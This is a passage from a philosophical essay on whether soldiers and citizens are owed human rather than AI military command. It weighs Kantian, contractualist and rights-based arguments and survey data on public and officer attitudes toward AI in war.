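Fisher's proposal is open to a Kantian objection of its own, since it uses the volunteer to show the president what killing is. The argument for it is also mostly instrumental, because the proposal is meant to prevent wars that a president would start too lightly. Applied to Case A, it would require the general to kill one of his soldiers by hand before the attack. Including that soldier, the expected toll would be 301 under the AI's plan and 401 under the staff's, so the general would have no more reason than before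 to choose the staff's. In Case B, a prime minister who wanted war might be unable to go through with the killing, and might settle instead, as the AI recommends. If Fisher was right, leaders should have to confront the deaths they order, whether a person or an AI drew up the plan.

### Losing the sense of tragedy

An estimate of 300 expected deaths can distance leaders from the people killed as effectively as a code name can. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, fears that leaders who rely on AI will lose their "tragic sensibility" about war, meaning their recognition that foresight has limits, uncertainty is permanent and unrestrained ambition is dangerous.

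Renic considers two just war principles that seem especially well suited to AI: one forbids wars without a reasonable prospect of success, and the other discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate. He admits that humans have a dismal record on both. Throughout history, leaders have overestimated their chances, and they have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration. In 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

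He still doubts that AI would do better. Success means different things in different wars, so a database of past wars is a poor guide to whether success for Ukraine would mean surviving, recovering the territory it has lost since 2022 or retaking Crimea. He is more worried that AI would lead people "away from the right questions". In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and neglected the country's history and culture. In Libya in 2011, NATO was always going to defeat Gaddafi's regime. A decision-support system would surely have confirmed this, but it would not have prompted anyone to ask what would happen to the country afterwards, and slave markets later appeared on the Libyan coast.

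Much of this is a prediction that leaders who use AI will make worse decisions, but the hard case rules that out. A superior AI strategist might also have warned NATO about the aftermath if someone had asked it for a ten-year forecast. Renic's point about questions is stronger than his point about answers, because someone has to think to ask. He insists that what counts as a just peace, and how much to sacrifice for it, are moral and political questions. This applies to Case B, where a cabinet absorbed in the forecasts might forget that it still had to decide what the province was worth. But if the cabinet decides to fight, its sorrow over the decision does not reduce the number of deaths.

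Part of Renic's worry might still apply even if leaders' decisions did not get worse. Suppose a minister approves an attack between two phone calls about her travel arrangements and never thinks of it again. The decision may be right, but the families of the dead could reasonably feel insulted. Citizens plausibly have a claim to leaders who take these deaths seriously. A leader could satisfy that claim by reading the AI's plan carefully and remaining troubled by it, without adding any expected deaths.

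Using such systems may gradually make this kind of seriousness rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, reach a conclusion close to Renic's from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. They argue that officers who keep deferring to AI will lose their practical wisdom, even if deferring makes their decisions more accurate. They also think that officers who routinely ignore tools that could improve their decisions may lack prudence, which seems to describe a general who insists on the staff's plan. Erskine and Miller report a more hopeful view from Karina Vold, who expects AI to strengthen commanders' reasoning by narrowing their options, helping them visualise the situation and offsetting fatigue.

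If officers' judgment does fade, there are ways to preserve it that risk fewer lives than letting them plan real battles. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and generals could practise planning against the AI in exercises. Using a deadlier plan to keep a general in practice would sacrifice soldiers' lives for his training.

### Machines above people

Sparrow and Henschke maintain one of their objections when they turn to human commanders. They find it hard to avoid the sense that something would be wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. The argument is that an arrangement can wrong people by expressing something false and demeaning about them, even if it benefits them. Putting humans under the command of machines seems to express that machines are more important than humans, or at least better, when humans are valuable in a way that machines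 are not.

A machine can be better at a task without mattering more than the people who follow its instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance computer on one of them had told the crew to climb, but they followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Pilots must now follow the computer when it conflicts with the controller, but this rule does not imply that computers matter more than passengers.

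A defender could say that AI military command means something different from a cockpit alarm, because an alarm does not send anyone to die. But its meaning seems to depend partly on what the plan does. If the AI's plan sacrificed fifty soldiers to save an expensive drone that the army could easily replace, the soldiers would be right to think that the army valued a machine above them, as they would if a human colonel had given the order. In Case A, the AI's plan puts the soldiers' survival ahead of the authority of human planners, which hardly suggests that the soldiers matter less than machines.

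The meaning also depends on how people talk about the order. Sparrow says in the podcast that a soldier at a checkpoint who explains that a computer told him to be there probably won't help win over the population of an occupied territory. The residents might conclude that nobody had thought them worth a person's attention. They might feel differently if he said that his captain had sent him and could answer their questions, even if the captain had used the same computer.

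### Killed by an enemy's machine or risked by one's own

Philosophers and lawyers have debated whether autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality and should therefore not have power of life and death over humans. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill, much like a criminal trial, requires human judgment and may not be delegated to an automated process.

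Sparrow's 2016 article "Robots and Respect" is more cautious. He thinks that even enemies owe each other a basic recognition of their humanity, which an autonomous weapon may fail to show. But he admits that the strongest version of this argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use to kill, whether using it shows disrespect is largely a matter of convention, and such conventions can differ widely. Herodotus tells of Greeks who would not eat their dead fathers for any sum of money, and of Indians who were equally horrified at the idea of burning theirs.

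The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher rejects the appeal to dignity. He doubts that it matters to the victims of an air raid whether the aircraft has a pilot, and thinks that living under the constant threat of attack can be degrading in either case. The example of older weapons supports his view, since neither a landmine nor a shell that a gun crew fires at a point on a map gives its victim a chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

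Heyns's and Asaro's objections mostly don't apply to a soldier whose own side uses an AI to plan. The plan in Case A is meant to get the soldier home, whereas an autonomous weapon is meant to kill its target. Nobody has condemned the soldier, so he doesn't need the safeguards of a trial.

Birnbacher's reply is also weaker when applied to AI command. Someone killed by a missile may never learn whether a person aimed it, but a soldier under AI command may know for months where his orders come from. He also has to carry them out himself, whereas killing someone doesn't require the victim's cooperation. The republican and expressive objections therefore fit command better than killing.

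The cases also differ in who benefits. If one side uses autonomous weapons to protect its own troops, the enemy suffers any disrespect the weapons involve and gets nothing in return. In Case A, the soldiers who would suffer any disrespect also gain from the better plan.

Sparrow and Henschke find it difficult to see how it could be permissible to let machines kill people if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do. An army that used autonomous weapons but refused to have AI generals would be claiming a respect for its own soldiers that it denied to the enemy. It is easier to defend the reverse position, which welcomes an AI that plans safer routes for one's own troops but opposes weapons that choose whom to kill.

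### Disrespect in the deadlier plan

If the general in Case A told his soldiers that he was using the staff's deadlier plan because he respected them too much to follow a machine, many of them would probably think he had misunderstood respect. Respecting people includes caring whether they live, and a soldier who dies because of this decision has died so that the order would come from people rather than a machine. By Kant's test, the general may be the one using people merely as means, since he risks their lives to uphold an ideal of command that they may not share.

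A defender can reply that respect for persons often forbids acts that would save lives. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, although a market might save some people on their waiting lists. If respect can forbid these ways of saving lives, perhaps it can forbid AI command too.

But the rule against killing the healthy patient protects him from losing his life for the benefit of others, and the ban on selling kidneys protects poor people who might sell out of desperation. In Case A, the danger is evenly spread, so every soldier is one percentage point safer under the AI's plan and nobody loses for the benefit of others.

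A defender might also say that the general doesn't intend the additional deaths but foresees them as a side effect of keeping humans in command, which is different from using those who die as tools. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't clear him of disrespect, because a factory owner who leaves out guard rails to save money disrespects his workers even though he doesn't intend anyone to fall.

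The reply to the respect argument is weaker if the AI's plan concentrates the danger. Suppose the plan sends a company of 300 on a diversion that will kill them all, so that the other 9,700 can reach the city unharmed. The expected number of deaths is still 300, but for those soldiers the risk has risen from 4 per cent to certainty. They would die for the benefit of others, as the healthy patient would. They would have the same complaint if a human general had planned the diversion.

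Armies have sometimes dealt with such missions by asking for volunteers. In the sieges of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the first soldiers through a breach in the walls were called the forlorn hope, and many of them had volunteered. A general could ask for volunteers for the AI's diversion too. It would matter a great deal that he asked in person and understood what he was asking, because people who face almost certain death plausibly have a claim to hear the request from someone who knows what it means. But he could meet that claim while using the AI's plan, so no one would have to use a worse one.

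The 300 people who would die in the pre-emptive strike are in a similar position to the company. The strike would save lives overall, but not theirs. If they are civilians who had no part in planning an attack, a cabinet that refuses to kill them based on a forecast it cannot explain is not showing disrespect in the way the general in Case A would be. Its own citizens could still complain that it had left them in danger. But the civilians' complaint is that they would be killed for other people's safety on evidence nobody can check, and it applies whether or not a machine supplied that evidence.

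## What citizens and soldiers say about who should decide

Arguments about human judgment in war often rely on guesses about what the people at risk would say. One such guess is that few soldiers would accept a deadlier plan just so their parents could blame a staff officer if they were killed. Surveys can test some of these guesses, but pollsters have asked much more about presidents and generals than about machines.

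### When officers and the president disagree

Feaver's principle that elected civilians have a right to be wrong has weak support among American voters. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport, in *No Right to Be Wrong*, surveyed 1,921 Americans online between 31 May and 23 June 2019, using a sample that roughly matched the population on traits such as age, education and region. They asked what a president should do when he disagrees with his senior officers. Nearly 40 per cent wanted him to approve a mission that the officers supported but he thought not worthwhile. Just over half wanted him to reject a mission that he thought worthwhile but the officers opposed, which would in effect give officers a veto. On how to use forces in battle, just over 45 per cent wanted him to follow the officers' advice against his own judgment.

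These respondents hardly distinguished between whether to fight and how to fight, though theorists of civilian control usually separate the two sharply. Their answers differed much more by party. The table gives the percentage of each group who wanted the president to follow advice that he disagreed with.

| Advice to the president | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers object to a mission | 39 | 51 | 59 |
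| Officers support a mission | 31 | 37 | 49 |
| Officers recommend a way to use forces | 35 | 47 | 52 |
| Civilian advisers object to a mission | 26 | 34 | 49 |
| Civilian advisers support a mission | 23 | 27 | 38 |

Donald Trump was president at the time. Democrats trusted the armed forces less than Republicans did but were more willing to let officers decide, and Krebs and colleagues think this was because they wanted the officers to restrain a president they distrusted. In 2013, with Barack Obama in office, 34 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats had said that a wartime president should basically follow the advice of the generals. By 2019 the figures were 11 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats. People whose answers change with the presidency are probably expressing their opinion of the president rather than a view about what citizens are owed.

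Party only partly explained respondents' willingness to defer to officers. Those most willing to do so would also defer to the president's civilian advisers, so some of them seem to respect expertise in general. They might also respect the expertise of a superior AI strategist, but respondents were not asked about that.

Officers seem much less keen than civilians for officers to have the final say on using military force. In 1998 and 1999, researchers at the Triangle Institute for Security Studies asked whether that say should belong to high-ranking officers or high-ranking civilian officials. Among civilians, 44.4 per cent chose the officers, but only 7.9 per cent of officers did. The civilians were a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 people, whereas the officers were simply those the researchers could reach, so the officers' figure is less reliable, though the gap is still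 very wide.

The 2019 sample included 209 people who had served in the armed forces. They were as willing as other respondents to let officers decide whether to use force, but less willing to let officers decide how to use it. Only 12 said they had entered through the draft, far too few to draw conclusions about conscripts.

### Congress and the president

Most Americans agree with Kant, at least in principle, that representatives should approve a war before it starts. According to Florida State University's *Americans' views on military force mixed* (2026), roughly 70 per cent say that presidents should get congressional approval before taking military action. A majority has said so since 1980, peaking at 86 per cent in 2013.

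But in 2026 the figure was 90 per cent among Democrats and 48 per cent among Republicans. Republican support fell from around 59 per cent before military action to 26 per cent after it began, while Democratic support stayed at about 95 per cent. Ryan Owens, who directs the institute behind the report, says that people don't apply the principle consistently when their own party holds the White House. A conscript who wanted his representatives' assent would therefore lose the support of many fellow citizens just as he was being sent to fight.

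Public trust in Trump, the human who decides, is low. In an AP-NORC (2026) poll of 1,133 adults on 19–23 February 2026, 56 per cent trusted him only a little or not at all to make the right decisions about using force abroad, and 27 per cent trusted him a great deal or quite a bit. On nuclear weapons, 92 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans had little or no trust in him (AP-NORC, *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas*, 2026).

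This distrust does not seem to make people want a machine to decide instead. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, 73 per cent of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and only 11 per cent did. Even among adults under 30, the most trusting group, only 22 per cent did.

### Machines and lethal force

Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults on 6–8 March 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. Three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and 73 per cent would require a human operator's approval before an AI system could take a life. Asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to kill, 57 per cent said no and 29 per cent said yes. The Pentagon had recently barred Anthropic's model because the company would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance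 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The news may have influenced some answers.

A February survey suggests that one reason for these views is doubt about AI's reliability. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of respondents thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75 per cent thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Respondents who want a human to decide only because they think AI is unreliable would lose that reason if it became reliable enough. Those who meant "always" literally would still want a human to decide, but the percentages do not separate the two groups.

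The widest international evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from recommending safe evacuation routes, through suggesting attack options during combat, to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

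Fully autonomous killing had the least support in all nine countries. People made few distinctions among the other uses, although they preferred non-lethal ones and liked each use less as the human role shrank. Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition, asking, for example, whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who strongly held this principle were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but the principle made little difference to their views of the other uses. The belief that AI benefits society best predicted support across all six uses, followed by hawkish views about military force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Some may think their country must not fall behind.

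All this fits Case A quite well. A general who reads the AI's plan and orders it makes a human decision, and publics that accept an AI suggesting attack options would probably accept one suggesting a route into the city. But these questions mostly concern the people an army kills rather than those it sends to fight, and none is about a machine that gives orders to soldiers or recommends surrendering a province.

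### If the machine were better

Very few pollsters have asked people to assume that the machine is better. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an early exception, an American experiment from 2015, in its review of opinion studies. Support for autonomous weapons was 41 per cent when the researchers presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when they said the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better. The result is more than a decade old. The researchers also changed the weapons' purpose and effectiveness at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point rise came from the soldiers' safety. Still, it suggests that many people drop their objections when lives are at stake.

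Competition can have a similar effect. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opposition fell when respondents imagined another country building them first.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found more stubborn resistance in studies published in 2018. Their participants disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Most people had not yet talked to a capable AI system, so the finding is best treated as a record of attitudes at the time.

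More recently, Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that most Americans would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. That explanation is slightly odd, because the question assumes that the AI is more accurate. Either respondents did not fully accept the assumption, or they wanted the human for some other reason. They may also have pictured a doctor looking at the scan in addition to the AI, which has little downside for the patient unless the doctor overrules a correct reading. Patients who wanted the doctor's reading to prevail in every disagreement would be asking for something much closer to the staff's plan in Case A.

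### Officers, cadets and the missing privates

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran the best experiment on military opinion, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will choose its generals and admirals. Each officer read a series of scenarios in which the army adopts a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, and whether it operated fully autonomously. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects trust on average.

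On a scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with humans. The highest number of civilian deaths reduced it by 0.31. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, roughly enough to offset the loss of human control. Some officers reasoned the same way. One wanted to see more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable. This officer valued accountability but thought high accuracy could make up for its absence. But another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

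Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe a technology used during a war, not an AI advising a cabinet on whether to start one. He also defines trust as the expectation that a system will perform reliably and separates it from judgments of legitimacy, so an officer could trust a system completely in this sense and still think it had no right to decide.

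Younger soldiers may be good at judging when to listen to a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task in May 2025, then let them change their answers after advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, at relying on the algorithm without trusting it too much or dismissing it too quickly. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill does not show whether they would want an algorithm to plan their battles.

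No published survey seems to ask enlisted soldiers or conscripts who should make the decisions that risk their lives. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko mentions studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, but says that they do not specifically address trust and mostly describe opinions without testing what causes them. The officers and cadets in the American experiments are volunteers who command others or soon will. A private who has to carry out a dangerous order might well answer differently, and a conscript even more so.

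A conjoint experiment could ask soldiers to choose between an attack planned by human officers and one planned by an AI, varying each soldier's chance of dying. Suppose soldiers chose the human plan when both risks were 3 per cent, but switched to the AI plan when the human plan's risk rose to 4 per cent and the AI plan's stayed the same. They would be showing a preference for human planning, but not one strong enough to accept one extra death per hundred soldiers.

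### Consent when nobody dies

A similar experiment on a different question suggests that people can care about more than the death toll. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, surveyed 3,360 American adults about the Braam, a fictional minority whose government threatens them with ethnic cleansing. Each respondent compared five pairs of American plans to rescue the Braam. The plans varied at random in how many of the Braam wanted the intervention, how many Braam and how many other civilians would die, and how likely the rescue was to succeed.

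Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if almost all of the Braam supported it than if almost none did. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 95 per cent had an equally large effect. Respondents were 24 points less likely to choose a plan if 2,000 Braam were expected to die than if none were. Consent still mattered when Dill and colleagues looked only at plans with no expected civilian casualties. That finding is unusual, because earlier research mostly found that Americans judge wars by their consequences. Even their objections to nuclear weapons seem to come largely from the expected effects.

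Consent mattered no more for risky plans than for safer ones, so respondents probably did not value it only as a sign that things would go well. They may still have imagined benefits that the scenario left out, such as a more lasting peace in a country that had welcomed the intervention. But the simplest reading is that they thought it wrong to rescue people who did not want to be rescued. The effect of consent hardly varied with respondents' political party, unlike the answers about presidents and generals.

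Respondents' support rose steadily as more of the Braam agreed, with no jump at a majority, and some results suggest that consent counted for less when expected casualties were very high. That looks more like a pro tanto claim than an absolute one. However, the people consenting were those the war was meant to benefit, not the soldiers who would fight it, and they consented to the intervention, not to the plan for it. Their consent corresponds most closely to the wishes of the province's inhabitants in Case B.

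### What opinion can settle

Surveys can help show whether people would waive a claim to human judgment. If nearly every soldier in an army preferred the AI's plans after hearing the numbers, its commanders could expect few objections to using them. But a soldier does not waive her claim by giving a pollster her opinion, and she cannot waive it for comrades who disagree.

Opinion is much weaker evidence about whether the claim exists. Dill and colleagues, who say that public opinion is "no repository for moral truth", mention a study in which just over half of American respondents supported a ban on torture. Prisoners' claim not to be tortured is no weaker because the majority was narrow, and they would still have it if support fell below half. People can also want things that nobody owes them, and human generals might be one of these.

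The argument that machine command is demeaning depends more directly on what people think, because the meaning of an order is partly a matter of convention. If soldiers in one army took an AI's plan as a sign that their commanders could not be bothered with them, and soldiers in another took it as a sign that theirs wanted them to come home alive, using it might be insulting in the first army and considerate in the second. To find out how his own soldiers would see it, a commander would need to ask them.

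## The charge that the claim protects leaders at the expense of lives

Suppose the general in Case A asks his soldiers, and all 10,000 would rather march under the AI's plan. If he orders the staff's plan anyway, in the name of the soldiers' claim to human judgment, they could reasonably suspect that he is protecting his own position. Sparrow and Henschke expect machine command to be hard, personally and institutionally, on people who have spent their lives developing the judgment that war now depends on. Officers may still be right about the value of human judgment, but they have a personal stake in the question.

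A critic could put the charge like this:

1. In Case A, each soldier has a 4 per cent chance of dying under the staff's plan and a 3 per cent chance under the AI's, and the plans are otherwise equal.
2. No soldier knows whether he will be among the dead, so each has reason to prefer the AI's plan.
3. A claim that all its holders have reason to give up does not protect them.
4. So a claim to have humans plan the battle does not protect the soldiers.
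5. The only other person who gains from a human plan is the leader who keeps the power to decide.
6. So the claim protects the leader, and 100 more soldiers are expected to die for it.

The charge applies only to versions of the claim that add deaths, so it does not count against having a general read the AI's plan and order it. It draws partly on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that commanders should not expose their troops to unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Henschke think that reaching an overall verdict on AI command would require resolving a conflict between Kantian and consequentialist intuitions, roughly between respecting each person and saving more lives. The charge mostly avoids that conflict, because each soldier can accept step 2 by thinking only about himself, without adding up lives.

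### What the general could tell each soldier

Contractualism, the moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives this kind of reasoning the most weight. Contractualists hold that an action is right only if people can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time and do not add them together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. None of the others has a complaint close to Ann's, so contractualists would save Ann however many headaches there are.

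How to compare complaints is less obvious when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante answer, on which a policy must be justifiable to each person given their prospects before the outcome is known. In one of his examples, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.

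Frick would choose Vaccine 2, and he argues for it by considering a single child. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then has an expected value of 8 for her, and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for each of the other children. Frick concludes that we should choose an option if it has the highest expected value for every person, which philosophers call the ex ante Pareto principle.

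On the same scale, the staff's plan in Case A is worth 9.6 to each soldier and the AI's plan 9.7. Only a general who follows the AI's plan can tell each soldier that he did what was best for that soldier given what anyone knew.

These figures don't include any value a soldier might place on having people make the plan. For a soldier of twenty who expects to live another sixty years, an extra percentage point of risk shortens his expected life by 0.6 years, or about seven months. If he would give up seven months to have human planners, step 2 is false for him. I doubt many soldiers would, but doing so would not be irrational.

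### Someone who would have lived

A soldier who dies at the bridge under the AI's plan, but would have survived under the staff's, may not care that the AI's plan gave him a better chance. Ex post contractualists give his complaint full weight because, as Zameska (2025) explains in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, they do not discount a harm for being unlikely. Scanlon originally took this view, although Rüger notes that he has since changed his position and credited Frick. In the vaccine case, an ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2 and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg.

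But the ex post objection applies to both plans in Case A. If each soldier's fate under one plan is independent of his fate under the other, about 288 soldiers (10,000 × 0.03 × 0.96) would die under the AI's plan but live under the staff's, and about 388 (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.97) would die under the staff's plan but live under the AI's. Nobody can name these soldiers, but Zameska points out that contractualists owe justification to actual people even when they cannot identify them. Soldiers in both groups have the same complaint, that they died when the other plan would have saved them.

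Because the complaints are equally strong, an ex post contractualist needs a way to break the tie. According to Rüger, Scanlon breaks it in favor of the greater number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism explains the reasoning with a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Tossing a coin would be right if there were one swimmer on each rock, so if the lifeguard tosses a coin here, any of the five can object that he is acting as if she were not there. By the same reasoning, the larger number breaks the tie between 388 complaints and 288, and the general should use the AI's plan.

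Someone who rejects the tie-breaker might toss a coin between the plans, which would mean 350 expected deaths. But a case for tossing a coin is not a case for the staff's plan. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under, and the AI's plan does better on both.

The choice of test matters more when a plan concentrates the danger, as in the diversion that would kill a whole company of 300 and nobody else. If the general has already named the company, Frick's approach favours the staff's plan, even though it would kill more soldiers, because the soldiers in the doomed company have the strongest complaint. If a clerk has drawn the company by lot and sealed the result in an envelope, every soldier has a 3 per cent chance of being in the doomed company, and Frick's approach favours the diversion.

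Rüger does not believe that sealing an envelope can make such a difference. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot at one box of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at 25 boxes of heavy glass, disfiguring the hostages inside. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Rüger values life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10, so each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52). Frick would have to let him do it. Rüger thinks this amounts to sacrificing one person to spare many others a minor harm, which contractualists set out to avoid.

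His objection does not rescue the staff's plan in Case A, where the harm on both sides is death and the danger is evenly spread. But a critic should not use step 2 to defend a plan that looks good to every soldier only because nobody has opened the envelope.

### Giving up a claim

According to step 3, a claim does not protect people who all have reason to give it up. This is doubtful as a general rule. A homeowner may have an excellent reason to accept a generous offer for her house, but her right still protects her if she foolishly refuses, so the buyer cannot move in without her agreement.

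Whether the claim to human judgment works like this depends on what rights are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) describes two main theories. Will theorists think a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. For example, the owner of a computer can let a friend use it or refuse, and someone who was promised something can release the person who promised it. On this theory, the soldiers in Case A can release the general from any duty to use human planners. Once they have all done so, he no longer respects any claim of theirs by insisting on the staff's plan. If they have not, he should ask them when there is time, because they may have a reason to agree without having agreed.

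Will theory is awkward for defenders who think nobody can waive the claim, because under the theory a right's holder must be able to waive it. Critics regard this as a serious defect, since the right not to be enslaved seems to be one that nobody can waive.

Interest theorists think the function of a right is to further its holder's interests. They can accept unwaivable rights, because being unable to give something up is sometimes good for a person. A worker who cannot sign away safety rules need not fear that her employer will press her to. An unwaivable claim to human judgment might similarly protect soldiers from officers who wanted to try an unproven machine. But the AI in Case A is already proven, and a claim that nobody could waive would expose every soldier to an extra percentage point of risk.

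On Raz's version of the interest theory, a person has a right if some aspect of his well-being is a sufficient reason to put others under a duty. Most soldiers have a much stronger interest in surviving than in having a human planner. Matthew Kramer's version requires only that a right typically serve the interests of a holder of that kind. Human planning may well meet this standard now, while machines still make mistakes that officers catch, but it would not in an army where the AI's plans were usually safer. Interest theorists therefore have good reason to accept step 3 in Case A, while will theorists can reject it and still tell the general to do what his soldiers want.

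Contractualists have their own reason to doubt step 3. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractualism tests this idea with a city that has to remove hazardous waste. Officials can warn everyone to stay indoors, but some people will ignore the warning and damage their lungs. Or they can remove the waste in secret, which will hurt fewer people but give the victims no chance to avoid the harm. Many people would want the warning, even though it leads to more injuries.

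If people can reasonably prefer a say to greater safety, perhaps soldiers can too. However, the warning gives each resident a choice that might save her, since she can stay indoors. The staff's plan preserves a choice only for the staff, because the private has to cross the bridge that somebody else has chosen whichever plan the general adopts.

### Waiving for other people

Even if every soldier can waive his own claim, 9,990 of them cannot waive the claims of the other ten. An owner's right to her computer normally includes an immunity, so others have no power to waive, cancel or transfer her claim. If a majority could waive a soldier's claim for him, he would lack this protection. Similarly, a trade union that can agree a wage for all its members cannot forgive a foreman on behalf of a member he hit.

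It does not follow that ten soldiers can impose the staff's plan on everyone. The majority also have claims that the general not expose them to needless danger, and they have not waived those either. A refuser loses a plan made by humans if the staff's plan is rejected, while each of his comrades loses a percentage point of safety if it is adopted. Most people would think the comrade's complaint is stronger. But if the refuser's were stronger, a strict contractualist would have to side with the ten against the 9,990, just as he sides with Ann against the people with headaches.

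Armies have dealt with deep objections by excusing the objector instead of changing the plan. In the Second World War, Desmond Doss refused on religious grounds to carry a weapon, so he served as a US Army medic and received the Medal of Honor for rescuing wounded men on Okinawa. A soldier whose conscience forbids her to follow a machine's plan could perhaps work in a hospital. The army cannot make such an arrangement for every objection or in every battle, and when it cannot, she may be right that it has overridden her claim.

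Even if no conscript can validly waive the claim, because he is serving under compulsion, the general still has to choose a plan and justify it to him. A doctor treating an unconscious patient does what is best for the patient, unless the patient has already refused it. The general has a similar reason to choose the AI's plan for a conscript who has not objected. He cannot give this reason to a conscript who objects, but he can say that the alternative would have exposed other conscripts to greater danger without their agreement.

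All this assumes that each soldier holds the claim separately. If a whole people holds it together, as citizens hold the power to choose a government, a majority of the citizens, rather than of the soldiers, may be able to exercise it for everyone. Even if all 10,000 soldiers in Case A preferred to stay in their barracks, where they could not die in the battle, the army would still have a duty to the besieged city.

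### Power held in trust

According to step 5, the leader is the only other person who gains from human decision. This assumes that a leader's power exists for the leader's benefit, but the powers of an office usually don't exist for the benefit of the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on rights gives the example of a judge who can sentence someone to life in prison. No interest of hers in doing so could justify giving her that power. Similarly, parents may have a right to child benefit payments, but the children's interests justify that right.

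This suggests the defender's best reply to the charge, which is that the claim protects the citizens' equal share in ruling, which leaders only hold in trust. When a cabinet decides on war, it exercises a power that belongs to the citizens, who can take it back. The minister may lose some prestige if a machine decides instead, but the citizens lose their share in the decision.

A critic may object that, in a country of twenty million voters, it would be strange to accept a higher risk of death for one twenty-millionth of a say. But the value of a vote does not seem to depend mainly on its chance of changing the result. A government that took the vote away from one woman would wrong her even if no election in her lifetime would be close. Some people have also risked their lives for equal standing. In 1964 members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner,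 who were working to register black voters in Mississippi. But these men accepted the danger themselves, while the general in Case A would be imposing it on others.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer describes an officer in the field as responsible upward, through his commanders, to the sovereign people, and downward to each of the soldiers he commands. The charge concerns his responsibility to his soldiers. Defenders of the claim reply that his responsibility to the people has a purpose other than flattering leaders.

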